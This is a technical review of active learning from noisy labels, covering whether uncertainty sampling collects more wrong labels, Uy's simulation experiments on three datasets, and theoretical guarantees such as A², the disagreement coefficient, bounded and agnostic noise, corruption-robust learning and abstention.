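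Researchers call uncertainty from lack of data epistemic and uncertainty from real ambiguity aleatoric. Only aleatoric uncertainty should coincide with what people find difficult. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) separated the two in a task with 23 categories of emotion. Categories with more aleatoric uncertainty also had more disagreement between annotators, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.56 for two ways of training the model. With only 23 categories, the confidence intervals were wide (0.10 to 0.78 for the correlation of 0.49). On test data, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.42.

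In the same work's active-learning runs, BALD's performance collapsed while entropy sampling and random labelling stayed stable, which fits poorly with the noise-seeking argument. BALD selects examples whose labels would reveal most about the model's parameters, so it should skip those that are merely ambiguous. Entropy sampling has no such safeguard. A single collapse could have many causes, but if ambiguous examples were the main danger, BALD should have held up better than entropy sampling.

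*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), which compared 11 indicators of difficulty across 29 models, also found that human and model-based assessments do not always align. In particular, the estimates that active learners use did not match disagreement between annotators.

Two findings give more support to the idea that asking about hard cases collects more wrong labels. *dopanim* (2024), a collection of pictures of easily confused animals, includes an experiment in which uncertainty sampling chose 100 pictures at a time. People had taken almost a second longer to label the chosen pictures than randomly drawn ones, which suggests the chosen pictures were harder, though slow answers need not be wrong. Ahadi and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to 589 answers from the music workers and found that the error rate rose with the classifier's entropy. A logistic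 curve can only rise or fall over its whole range, so this is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its shape.

The evidence suggests that the examples a model is uncertain about are somewhat harder than average for people too, though how much harder varies a lot between tasks. To get better evidence, researchers would need to have people label both an active learner's queries and a random sample, then compare the error rates.

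### Whether errors near the boundary do more harm

In the threshold example, a wrong answer at 0.5 does far more damage than one at 0.3125, which is close to the threshold. This contradicts the premise that wrong labels do more harm near the boundary, which sounds plausible because those labels determine where the boundary goes. The mistakes that ruin a search are the early ones, about inputs far from the boundary, which a competent expert should find easy to label.

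Something similar can happen with logistic regression, a standard classifier that fits a straight boundary and gives each label a probability. Training penalises each label by −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. If an expert gives a negative label to an example far on the positive side, where the model puts the probability of positive at 99%, the penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. The same mistake on an example near the boundary, with a 55% probability of being positive, has a penalty of only 0.8. The distant error therefore has more influence on the boundary. Many correct labels nearby will offset this, but an active learner with a small budget may have collected very few labels that far out.

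Still, the noise-seeking argument doesn't strictly need this premise. A learner that collects 25% wrong labels where random labelling collects 10% is at a disadvantage even if each wrong label does only average harm. It does better than random labelling only if its hard questions are useful enough to make up for the worse answers.

A small calculation suggests that hard examples are often worth asking about, even though the expert mislabels more of them. The information a reply gives about the true label is the entropy of the reply minus the entropy due to the expert's errors. If the model correctly assigns an easy example a 99% probability of being positive, and the expert errs on 5% of such cases, the reply has an entropy of 0.32 bits. Of this, 0.29 bits are noise, leaving about 0.04 bits of information. If the model assigns a hard example a 50% probability, and the expert errs on 30% of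 such cases, the reply has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.88 is noise, leaving 0.12. The hard example therefore yields about three times as much information, although its label is six times as likely to be wrong. The two yield equal information when the expert's error rate on hard examples reaches about 39%.

This calculation favors active learning because it assumes that the model's 99% confidence is justified and that the learner knows how often the expert errs. A learner that takes every reply as final, as bisection does, may gain nothing from the 0.12 bits. Still, the calculation gives some reason to doubt that moderately concentrated errors would eliminate the benefit of active learning.

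### Uy's experiment

Uy set out to measure exposure and location separately, using three public datasets with two categories each:

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 569 | 30 | Malignant or benign tumours |
| Banknote Authentication | 1,372 | 4 | Two classes of banknote |
| MAGIC Gamma Telescope | 19,020 | 10 | Gamma-ray signals or background |

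Each run began with 20 correct labels. The learner, a logistic regression, then requested labels five at a time until it had 120, choosing examples either at random or by uncertainty sampling. Uy repeated every comparison with 100 random seeds, and each seed gave both strategies the same data split and starting labels. Uy tested nine average label error rates from 0 to 30%. At each nonzero rate, errors were either equally likely for every example or more likely for examples that were difficult for a separate model, a random forest. Both strategies drew on the same set of corrupted labels, so their exposure to wrong labels could differ only because they selected different examples.

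The main measure was balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives), averaged over all budgets from 20 to 120. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling beat random labelling by 1.77 percentage points on Breast Cancer, 1.45 on Banknote and 1.09 on MAGIC. These leads are small enough that label errors would reverse them if they lowered active learning's accuracy by only a point or two more than random labelling's.

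Uy then tested whether errors concentrated on difficult examples shrink this lead more than evenly spread errors at the same average rate. On Breast Cancer, they shrank it by 0.84 to 1.26 points more at all six rates from 2.5% to 20%, but the effect was not statistically significant at 25% and 30%. Banknote and MAGIC showed no reliable effect at any rate after correction for 24 comparisons. If the noise-seeking argument is right, the effect should appear on all three datasets.

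Uy ran a control with matched exposure to test whether the location of wrong labels matters apart from their number. Suppose difficulty-dependent errors average 10% overall, but 25% of the labels that uncertainty sampling collects are wrong. The control then runs uncertainty sampling with errors spread evenly at a rate of 25%, so the learner gets about as many wrong labels, but on different examples. For each seed, Uy set the control's error rate to the mean from the other 99 seeds. If errors on difficult examples do extra harm, the learner should perform worse with difficulty-dependent errors than in the control.

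After the correction, none of the 24 comparisons showed significantly more harm from errors concentrated on difficult examples than from evenly spread errors. In two comparisons on MAGIC, at average error rates of 10% and 15%, the learner did better with errors on the difficult examples, by 1.38 and 1.89 points. Uy doesn't identify the reason. Part of the reason may be that logistic regression penalizes errors far from the boundary, and evenly spread errors fall more often on the easy examples there.

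Averaged over the budgets, uncertainty sampling did at least as well as random labelling on every dataset, with both kinds of error, at rates up to 30%. It came closest to falling behind on Breast Cancer with difficulty-dependent errors at 30%, where it led at 13 of the 20 budgets after the start but was 0.24 points behind at the last one (confidence interval −1.33 to 0.91).

The absence of a crossover is weaker evidence than it seems, because of how the simulation works. The 45% cap that Uy put on every example's error rate leaves less room, as the average rises, for hard examples to be worse than easy ones. The formula for γ is

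γ = 0.9 × min{ρ/d̄, (0.45 − ρ)/(1 − d̄)},

where ρ is again the average error rate and d̄ the average difficulty. With d̄ = 0.2, it gives these error rates:

| Average error rate | Easiest examples | Hardest examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 26.6% | 43.5% |

At an average error rate of 10%, the hardest examples are about 20 times as error-prone as the easiest. At 30%, they are only 1.6 times as error-prone, so the errors are spread nearly evenly. This may be why the effect on Breast Cancer faded at the two highest rates. The experiment therefore tested errors that were either strongly concentrated in hard examples or very common, but not both. It did not test an expert who is almost always right about easy cases but wrong more than half the time about hard ones.

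The study has other limits, most of which Uy acknowledges. No human made any of the errors. The examples that were hard for the random forest may not have been hard for the logistic regression, in which case uncertainty sampling would not have favored the corrupted labels, and that could explain the lack of an effect on Banknote and MAGIC. The 20 guaranteed labels protected the learner from the early mistakes that do the most damage in a threshold search. The control matched exposure only on average and only at the final budget. Uy, an independent researcher working alone, fixed the hypotheses before seeing the results but did not register them publicly. Given the number of repetitions, the study is fairly good evidence against a large and general effect, but it can't rule out smaller effects, or large ones with other kinds of model.

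### Where random labelling wins

Other comparisons are less favorable to active learning. Ahadi and colleagues compared entropy sampling with random selection on five datasets, using simulated labelers of varying skill. In both cases, the examples went to labelers at random. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of actual positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

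| Dataset | Random, milder noise | Entropy, milder noise | Random, harsher noise | Entropy, harsher noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.404 | 0.364 | 0.230 | 0.205 |
| Ionosphere | 0.907 | 0.915 | 0.099 | 0.108 |
| Sonar | 0.718 | 0.706 | 0.302 | 0.179 |
| Spambase | 0.904 | 0.879 | 0.230 | 0.143 |
| Covertype | 0.396 | 0.388 | 0.006 | 0.009 |

By Ahadi and colleagues' own figures, random selection beat entropy sampling on four of the five datasets under the milder noise, though only slightly on Sonar and Covertype. Entropy sampling did better on Ionosphere, although they write that random selection won on every dataset. Under the harsher noise, random selection won on three datasets, but both strategies scored so badly on all five that the difference hardly matters.

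The way these labelers make mistakes explains much of the result. Under the milder rule, a labeler of accuracy a always gives a wrong label when e(1 − a) is at least 0.2, where e is the current model's entropy on the example, and always gives a correct one otherwise. A labeler with an accuracy of 0.5 is thus wrong about every example with an entropy of at least 0.4, and one with an accuracy above 0.8 never makes a mistake. Because the errors depend on the model's current uncertainty, a labeler could become reliable on an example merely because the model had grown more confident about it. No real annotator behaves like this. The simulation tests an extreme form of the premise about experts, and under those conditions random labelling does usually win.

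Shafir and colleagues studied image classifiers trained with very few labels, on CIFAR-100 and a 50-category subset of ImageNet. They compared each strategy's accuracy with that of random selection, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. They set budgets by the expected number of correct labels, so a target of four per category with 100 categories and 50% noise required 800 labels. Drawing on earlier work by Hacohen and Weinshall, they say that uncertainty-based strategies do well with hundreds of labels per category but may do worse than random selection with only a few. With so few labels, strategies that pick typical examples and spread them over the data work better.

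Wrong labels can hurt those strategies too, for a reason unrelated to hard cases. In many of these experiments every image was equally likely to get a wrong label, so the expected share of wrong labels was the same for every strategy. But a coverage strategy uses one example to represent its whole neighbourhood. If that example's label is wrong, the strategy still treats the neighbourhood as covered and requests no more labels there. Shafir and colleagues designed their method to return to such neighbourhoods. Like bisection, coverage strategies collect too few redundant labels to expose an error, wherever it falls.

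Standard strategies can also lose to random selection when nobody has added label errors. On ImageNet-100, Goel and colleagues measured 69.5% accuracy for random selection, against 69.1% and 68.7% for two established diversity strategies, CDAL and CoreSet. When category sizes were very unequal, random selection scored 42.3%, against 41.9% and 42.1%. The differences are small and the accuracy figures average only three runs, but they show why it is risky to blame label noise whenever random selection wins. Goel and colleagues describe their own strategy, which scored 72.1%, as more robust to synthetic label noise, but they report no experiment with such noise.

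### Why the results differ

The simulated experts of Uy and of Ahadi and colleagues differ most clearly in which model's difficulties they share. Uy's expert errs on examples that a separate model found difficult before training began, but it is never more likely to be wrong than right, and uncertainty sampling keeps its lead. Ahadi and colleagues' labelers err where the learner itself is currently unsure, and always err once its entropy is high enough, so uncertainty sampling usually loses. Real annotators probably fall between the two. The weak correlations that Singh and Pakrashi found put them nearer to Uy's expert, although on a task such as reading emotions from faces they would be closer to Ahadi and colleagues' labelers.

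Both the error rate and the pattern of errors matter. With two categories, collecting more labels on similar examples will eventually reveal the right answer if the error rate is below one half, but will reinforce the wrong answer if it is above one half. With 100 categories, a learner can tolerate much higher error rates if the errors are scattered. When 80% of labels are wrong and spread evenly over the other 99 categories, the right label still appears 20% of the time and each wrong one only 0.8%. The learner can't tolerate such high rates if an annotator always confuses the same two categories.

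The effect of the label budget is hard to separate from the effect of the model. Uy found that active learning helped most when labels were scarce. In a longer run on Breast Cancer with correct labels, its lead peaked at 2.47 points with 35 labels and shrank to 0.27 with 400. Shafir and colleagues describe the opposite pattern for uncertainty-based strategies. But with two categories and 30 features, 35 labels may be enough to make a logistic regression's uncertainty useful for choosing what to label next. An image classifier trained on a few photographs for each of 100 categories is in a much worse position, and its uncertainty is a poor guide to that choice. Uy also readjusted how much individual examples could influence the model at every budget, which may have reduced the effect of wrong labels.

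The choice of metric can reverse a result even when every label is correct. On MAGIC with 120 correct labels, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered average precision, a measure of how well the classifier ranks examples, by 2.21. When Uy allowed only 1% of background events to pass as gamma rays, the share of real gamma rays the classifier found was 3.20 points lower after uncertainty sampling than after random labelling. With 10% allowed, it was 9.23 points lower. The dataset's documentation says that accepting background is the worse mistake and recommends judging classifiers at limits like these, so an astronomer following that advice would have preferred random labelling.

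### Which premises survive

Uncertainty sampling asks about examples near the current model's boundary, which is not necessarily the true one. The claim that experts err most on these examples holds only in a weaker form. People find them harder than average, but the cases that are hard for the model overlap only loosely with those that are hard for people, and an exposure of 25% against 10% is probably untypical. The claim that errors on these examples do extra harm has the least support. It fails in the threshold search, and Uy's control showed no reliable sign of it.

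The conclusion therefore applies under particular conditions, chiefly when the expert is wrong more often than right on the cases the model is uncertain about. Random labelling also does better in other conditions, but often because the learner has too few labels to estimate its own uncertainty, or because it has lost the redundancy that would have exposed a mistake. Uy recommends measuring the error rate among the acquired labels instead of relying on the rate for the whole pool. Having a second expert label 100 of the learner's queries and 100 random examples would give a rough estimate of both rates, as long as the second expert doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

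## What can be proved about active learning from wrong labels

Bisection discards half of the remaining thresholds after each label, so one wrong label can rule out the best threshold. Balcan and colleagues asked whether every learner that needs so few labels must be this vulnerable. Their algorithm A², short for "agnostic active", was the first active learner with a guarantee for arbitrary kinds of label error. On some problems it keeps the exponential saving, meaning that the number of labels grows with log(1/ε) rather than with 1/ε or faster. The saving depends on how common the wrong labels are and, even more, on where they fall.

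### Discarding classifiers in batches

A² begins with every classifier that the learner may output, and works in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the region of disagreement, which consists of the inputs that at least two surviving classifiers label differently.
2. Draw examples at random from that region and request their labels.
3. Use those labels to compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on each survivor's error rate within the region.
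4. Discard a classifier only if its lower bound is higher than some other survivor's upper bound.

If the region has not shrunk to half its size, the learner collects more labels and repeats the last two steps. Once the region has shrunk that much, the learner begins the next round in the smaller region.

Suppose the true threshold is 0.30 and the expert mislabels 10% of inputs at random. In the first round the region is the whole interval from 0 to 1, and a threshold at distance s from 0.30 has an error rate of 0.1 + 0.8s. Suppose also that 400 labels are enough to estimate every threshold's error rate to within 0.1. The upper bound on the true threshold's error rate is then about 0.2, so a rival is eliminated if its error rate is above 0.3. This removes every threshold more than 0.25 from 0.30 and leaves those from 0.05 to 0.55.

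In the second round, all 400 labels come from that half of the interval. A given distance from 0.30 now covers twice as large a share of the sampled region, so the same accuracy rules out thresholds more than 0.125 away.

| Round | Region at the start | Thresholds left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 0.175 to 0.425 |
| 3 | 0.175 to 0.425 | 0.2375 to 0.3625 |
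| 8 | 0.2961 to 0.3039 | 0.2980 to 0.3020 |

One wrong label among 400 changes an estimated error rate by only a quarter of a percentage point, so no single mistake can misdirect the search. As long as the confidence bounds hold, the best classifier is never eliminated. Its lower bound is at most its true error rate, which is at most any other classifier's true error rate, which is at most that classifier's upper bound.

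The learner stops when the size of the region, multiplied by the gap between the lowest upper bound and the lowest lower bound, is at most ε. It can ignore everything outside the region because the survivors all give the same labels there, so they share any mistakes. In the example the gap is 0.2, and eight rounds (3,200 labels) are enough for ε = 0.001. For ε = 0.000001 the learner needs 18 rounds (7,200 labels), whereas a passive learner would need about a thousand times as many labels as it did for ε = 0.001.

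The random draw in step 2 matters because labels can be wrong. If some classifier fits every label, a learner can query any examples, since one contradiction is enough to eliminate a candidate. Balcan and colleagues point out that with wrong labels, a classifier that does badly on the queried examples may still be the best one for the inputs as a whole. A² guards against eliminating that classifier by making each batch a fair sample of the region, which uncertainty sampling does not do.

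A² still requests labels for contested inputs, so it can collect many wrong labels. But Balcan and colleagues proved that, apart from a small adjustment to the confidence level, it never needs more than twice as many labels as a passive learner that uses the same kind of bounds.

A² can also find a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best using fewer labels than it would take to measure that error rate to the same precision. Estimating an error rate of about 10% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 3,500 random labels. A user of A² may therefore know that the classifier is close to the best available without knowing the error rate of either.

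### The disagreement coefficient

With thresholds, ruling out the poor classifiers quickly shrinks the region of disagreement. For other kinds of classifier it may hardly shrink at all. The disagreement coefficient, which Hanneke introduced in 2007, measures the difference. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) defines it as

θ(ε) = the largest value, over all r > ε, of P(DIS(B(h*, r))) / r.

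B(h*, r) is the set of classifiers that differ from the target h* on at most a fraction r of inputs, and DIS is the set of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers disagree. A learner that has narrowed its candidates to B(h*, r) must still query up to a fraction θr of randomly drawn inputs.

If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the thresholds within 0.01 of 0.30 disagree only between 0.29 and 0.31. That region contains 2% of inputs, so the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2. The ratio is the same for every smaller r, and θ is 2.

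Now suppose that each classifier labels one interval positive and everything else negative, and that h* labels every input negative. A classifier whose interval has width 0.01 differs from h* on 1% of inputs, but that interval could lie anywhere, so together these classifiers disagree about every input. The ratio is therefore 1/0.01, and θ(0.01) is about 100. Active learning can't help much here, even if the expert is perfect, because a learner has to check about 100 places to find out whether any interval containing 1% of inputs is positive.

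Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, gave the first analysis of the coefficient for decision trees, a popular type of classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input's features. The number of labels their learner needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size, provided that no path through the tree tests the same feature twice and the data have a regular, grid-like structure. They show that relaxing these assumptions makes the number of labels grow polynomially, so decision trees can lose the exponential saving even when every label is correct.

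### Error rates below one half

The exponential saving in the A² example depended on the error rate inside the region staying at 10% as the region shrank. Under bounded noise, no input's error rate exceeds a cap below one half, so the error rate inside the region also stays within that cap as the region shrinks. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy trace the result for thresholds to work by Burnashev and Zigangirov in 1974.

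For classifiers with many features, the sharpest result with a practical running time comes from Yan and Zhang (2017), in *Revisiting Perceptron*. Write η for the cap and d for the number of features. Their learner needs about

d/(1 − 2η)² × ln(1/ε)

labels, leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. They also proved that no active learner can do much better under the same conditions.

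The factor 1/(1 − 2η)² is the cost of telling a biased coin from its mirror image. If the right label comes back with probability 1 − η and the wrong one with probability η, the gap between them is 1 − 2η, and the number of tosses needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse of its square. With 30 features and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Cap on the error rate (η) | 1/(1 − 2η)² | Labels, constants omitted |
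|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 1.56 | 216 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 | 863 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 3,454 |
| 0.45 | 100 | 13,816 |

Raising η from 0.1 to 0.4 makes wrong labels at most four times as common but multiplies the number of labels by 16. At either error rate, the number grows only with ln(1/ε), so going from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.0001 doubles it.

Yan and Zhang's learner keeps a single flat boundary and rotates it whenever a label contradicts it. It queries examples drawn at random from a thin band a short distance from the boundary, rather than the closest examples, because a contradiction there shows more clearly which way to rotate. Each stage halves the angle between the current boundary and the true one.

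The result depends on strong assumptions, though. The true boundary must be flat and pass through the origin, and the inputs must be spread evenly over the surface of a sphere. Yan and Zhang say that the analysis extends to other spherically symmetric distributions and to densities that never fall too far below the uniform one. Real features are seldom distributed in any of these ways. Still, earlier efficient algorithms for the same setting either needed far more labels or were proved to work only for error rates up to about two in a million.

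Active learning helps less under Tsybakov noise, where the error rate may approach one half near the boundary. The expert in the earlier example has an error rate of 1/2 at the threshold, which falls by 0.01 with every 0.01 of distance. A learner whose threshold is off by Δ has an excess error of only Δ², because the expert's labels for the points it misclassifies are nearly random. To reach ε = 0.01, it must therefore find the threshold to within 0.1. At that distance the expert is right about 60% of the time, so an active learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² = 100 labels from that neighbourhood. A passive learner gets only about one label in ten from there, so it needs on the order of 1,000 labels in total.

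For this expert, the number of labels needed grows with 1/ε for an active learner and with 1/ε^1.5 for a passive one, so active learning still saves labels, but no longer exponentially. Zhu likewise reports that active learning is strictly better than passive learning under Tsybakov noise.

### Errors that can fall anywhere

The agnostic setting makes no assumption about where the errors are. A best-in-class error of ν = 0.1 could come from errors spread evenly across the inputs, which A² handles easily, or from errors that all lie close to the best threshold. In the second case, once the region of disagreement has shrunk to 20% of the inputs, half of the labels inside it may be wrong.

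Two candidates whose overall error rates differ by ε then differ by about ε/(2ν) inside the region. To measure a proportion that accurately takes on the order of (ν/ε)² labels. Balcan and colleagues proved that A² needs about this many for thresholds when ν is larger than ε, and Kääriäinen had shown that no active learner can avoid it. The lower bound is

number of labels ≥ a constant × ν²/ε².

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain the bound through an extreme case with only one possible input, whose label is nearly a fair coin toss. A medical version shows the role of ν. Suppose 20% of patients have a blood value of exactly 0.30, everyone below it is healthy, and everyone above it has the disease. Of the patients at 0.30, either 53% or 47% are ill, and the learner has to decide whether 0.30 counts as positive. The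 right choice gives an error rate of 0.2 × 0.47 = 9.4% and the wrong one 10.6%. The difference is more than the permitted ε of 0.01, so the learner can't just guess.

Only patients at 0.30 provide any information, so no query strategy can tell 53% from 47% with 95% confidence using fewer than about 750 of their labels. For every smaller ε there is a harder version of the problem, in which the proportions are closer to 50%.

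This removes the exponential saving whenever ν stays fixed while ε shrinks, because each halving of ε quadruples the number of labels needed. The saving remains if ν is small compared with ε. Balcan and colleagues proved that A² keeps it for thresholds when ν is below ε/16, which for ε = 0.01 means fewer than one wrong label in 1,600. Yan and Zhang's learner also keeps the saving when ν is slightly smaller than ε.

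Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy cite a second observation of Kääriäinen's, that active learning can still require on the order of 1/ε² labels when the expert always gives the same input the same label, as long as the rule behind those labels is not among the classifiers the learner may output. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) studied passive learning from such labels in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*. They found that the required sample size depends on the diameter of the set of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs on which two of them differ. If the diameter is a finite number K, the sample size grows at most as K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithms and the other properties of the set. If the diameter is infinite, as it is for thresholds on a line, the sample size still grows as 1/ε².

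Repetition matters in their finite case because a learner that memorizes the labels it has seen has no uncertainty left about those inputs, and if only a few inputs are disputed, it soon memorizes most of them. With infinitely many disputed inputs, the learner hardly ever sees the same one twice, so it can't tell fixed labels scattered without a pattern from coin tosses. Similarly, A² can cope with persistent error because it averages over different examples and never relies on repeating a question.

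### Whether active learning always helps

Active learning can still save labels in the agnostic setting, even though 1/ε² labels are unavoidable. Zhu states the common view that in the worst case it needs as many labels as passive learning. That is true of how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks, but it leaves out the effect of ν. In the medical example, a passive learner gets a patient at 0.30 only one time in five, so it needs about 3,760 random labels to collect the 750 useful ones.

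The general version of this comparison was unresolved for two decades. Ignoring constants and the complexity of the set of classifiers, the main term for passive learning is ν/ε². Earlier analyses of active learning gave θν²/ε², where θ is the disagreement coefficient. This is an improvement only if θ is less than 1/ν, which is 10 when ν = 0.1. Thresholds meet this condition, but the interval example does not.

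Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, removed θ from the leading term. He gave an algorithm whose leading term is smaller than that of passive learning by a factor proportional to ν, for every set of classifiers. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the leading terms are

- passive: ν/ε² = 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000;
- active: ν²/ε² = 0.01/0.0001 = 100.

These are not forecasts of how many labels anyone would need, because the constants could be large and both terms grow with the complexity of the classifiers. The ratio between the terms is more informative. Active learning has the largest relative advantage when errors are rare, which may seem backwards. At ν = 0.4 the leading terms differ by a factor of only 2.5.

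The leading term is the part of the formula that dominates once ε is small enough, and the word "always" in Hanneke's title applies to that part. The remaining terms grow more slowly as ε shrinks, but at realistic values of ε they can be bigger. Suppose that one of them is 1/ε:

| Permitted excess error (ε) | Passive leading term | Active leading term | A term of 1/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
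| 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The extra term is five times the active leading term at ε = 0.05 and equal to it at ε = 0.01. If the extra term were 20/ε instead, the active learner's total at ε = 0.01 would be 2,100, which is more than the passive leading term.

A term like this is realistic. With perfect labels, ν is zero and both leading terms vanish, but the interval example still takes about 1/ε queries. *Active Classification with Few Queries under Misspecification* (2024) proves a similar limit for classifiers that label a single input positive. Learning them in the agnostic setting takes at least on the order of 1/ε queries, even if the learner can ask broader questions than the label of one example. Hanneke's theorem therefore shows which method needs fewer labels when ν is above zero and the required accuracy is high enough, but not whether active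 learning will beat random selection for a team limited to 200 labels.

### An unknown amount of corruption

*Corruption Robust Active Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) compares a classifier with the labels the expert would have given without interference, whereas all the results so far compare it with the labels she actually gives. Examples arrive in a stream, and an adversary may change the label probabilities at any step. The amount of corruption at a step is the largest change the adversary makes to the probability of a positive label for any input. C is the total corruption over all n steps, and the learner doesn't know it.

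Chen and colleagues started with Robust CAL, a stream learner that works much like A² but discards poor classifiers at checkpoints spaced further and further apart. The usual rule discards a classifier if its errors exceed those of the current best one by more than a statistical margin. That margin shrinks as examples accumulate, even if the rate of corruption stays constant. They constructed a case in which the usual rule therefore discards the best classifier.

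They repair this by widening the margin by half the share of examples on which the two classifiers disagree. This works because a corrupted label can affect the comparison only if the classifiers disagree on that example. For example, the thresholds 0.30 and 0.50 disagree on 200 of 1,000 examples. If an adversary flips one label in eight, he flips about 25 of those 200, which changes the difference between the classifiers' error counts by 50. The extra margin allows for a change of 100. With the wider margin, the learner needs almost as few labels as it would without corruption, provided that the corruption up to each checkpoint is at most one eighth of the number of examples seen by then.

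The repaired rule fails if the corruption comes early. Suppose an adversary flips the first 100 labels in a stream of 10,000 and then stops. Only 1% of the stream is corrupted, but at a checkpoint after 64 examples, every label so far is false. The learner then permanently discards the best classifier, which is the bisection failure on a larger scale.

So Chen and colleagues designed another algorithm, CALruption, which never discards a classifier. It estimates how far each classifier is from the best one and uses this to set the probability of requesting each label. If the good classifiers disagree about an example, the algorithm will probably request its label. If only the poor ones disagree, it rarely requests the label, and it gives each label it does request extra weight to make up for those it skipped. The algorithm runs in periods, each four times as long as the one before, and bases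 its estimates mostly on the latest period, so a classifier that looked bad because of early corruption can recover.

If the stream has at least about 1/ε² examples, the excess error is guaranteed to be at most about ε + C/n, using about ν²n + log n + C labels. With ν = 0.1, ε = 0.01, n = 10,000 and C = 100, the excess error is at most 0.02 with about 210 labels, omitting constants. Without corruption, the number of labels matches that of Robust CAL.

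If C is 1,000, the guarantee allows an excess error of up to 0.11, while the bound for a passive learner that labels all 10,000 examples is ε + νC/n, or 0.02. *Corruption Robust Active Learning* acknowledges this gap in its conclusion, and also that its algorithm needs more unlabelled examples than Robust CAL. It leaves open whether a similar guarantee is possible against a stronger adversary. In the main results, the adversary may use the whole history of the stream but must choose the corruption before seeing the next example.

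### Classifiers that may abstain

In the medical example, the learner used 750 labels to decide whether to call a group of patients ill when either 53% or 47% of them were. Either answer is wrong about half the time, so the decision has little value. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy avoid using so many labels by letting the finished classifier abstain, but the expert still has to answer every query.

The learner's loss is 1 for a wrong label and 1/2 − p for an abstention, where p is a small positive number. With p = 0.01, the loss for an abstention is 0.49, slightly less than the average loss from a random guess. The learner's average loss must be close to that of the best classifier that never abstains. If it abstains on every patient at 0.30, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.098, compared with 0.094 for the best threshold. The excess of 0.004 is within the permitted 0.01, and the learner achieves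 it without any labels from those patients.

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy proved that this works in general. For any distribution of inputs and labels, their learner needs a number of labels on the order of

(d θ(ε/p) / p²) × log²(d/(pεδ)),

where d now stands for the VC dimension, a standard measure of how complex a set of classifiers is, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If the disagreement coefficient is bounded, as it is for thresholds, the number grows only with the square of log(1/ε). The exponential saving returns with no assumption about the errors, and even if no permitted classifier matches the expert's rule.

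The factor 1/p² reduces the advantage of abstaining. At p = 0.01 it is 10,000, whereas ν²/ε² is 100 at ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. Ignoring the logarithms, abstention with these values of p and ν needs fewer labels only when ε is below 0.001, and the logarithms lower that threshold further. If the penalty for abstaining is 0.40, the factor falls to 100. Abstention is therefore most useful when somebody else can settle the doubtful cases fairly cheaply.

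A classifier that is allowed to abstain could do so on cases it hasn't learned. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that theirs rarely abstains under bounded noise, where every case has a reasonably clear answer. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives a stronger guarantee, called proper abstention, under which the classifier abstains only where the true label is close to a fair coin toss. Its algorithm also runs efficiently and avoids the noise-seeking behaviour that Balcan and colleagues complained of, because it doesn't need to keep requesting labels for examples it may leave undecided.

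### What the guarantees measure

The agnostic guarantees measure error against the labels supplied. A² would therefore learn the doctor's outdated cut-off of 0.55, just as bisection does, and more labels would only bring its estimate closer to that cut-off.

CALruption's guarantee does apply to the uncorrupted labels, but it can't help with this doctor. Her labels between 0.30 and 0.55 are always the reverse of the true ones, so the corruption is 1 at every step, C equals n, and the bound on the excess error is more than 100%. The bound would be just as useless if she were always wrong about one blood value and right about all the others.

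Hanneke (2011) noted in *Rates of convergence in active learning* that results like those for A² concern a fixed set of classifiers of limited expressiveness, so the learner may never reach the lowest error that the data allow. For example, if every threshold classifier has high error, a learner guaranteed to come within 0.01 of the best one's error will still have high error.

### Labels that react, and searches that take too long

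Balcan and colleagues describe their approach as making no assumption about how errors arise, even in adversarial situations, but they do assume that the examples come from one fixed distribution and that the expert's chance of giving each label stays the same throughout. An expert who tires after 500 questions breaks the second assumption, and so does an opponent who waits to see what the learner asks.

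In the A² example, an adversary could watch the first 400 queries and flip every label between 0.30 and 0.56. That would be a little over 100 labels, or about 0.1% of a pool of 100,000 examples, and the learner would then discard 0.30 for good. CALruption allows the corruption to depend on earlier queries, but it counts every step at which the adversary is ready to corrupt a label, whether or not the learner requests that label. An expert who lies only when asked does much more damage with the same number of lies.

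Computing time is the other obstacle, because step 3 of A² needs bounds for every surviving classifier. That is easy for thresholds, since a pool of 1,000 points has only 1,001 distinct ones. But with 30 features, a flat boundary through the origin can divide 1,000 points in about 10⁵⁶ ways. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2009) raises this objection to earlier methods, which typically had to list all the classifiers or a representative set of them. Chen and colleagues say that neither Robust CAL nor CALruption runs efficiently.

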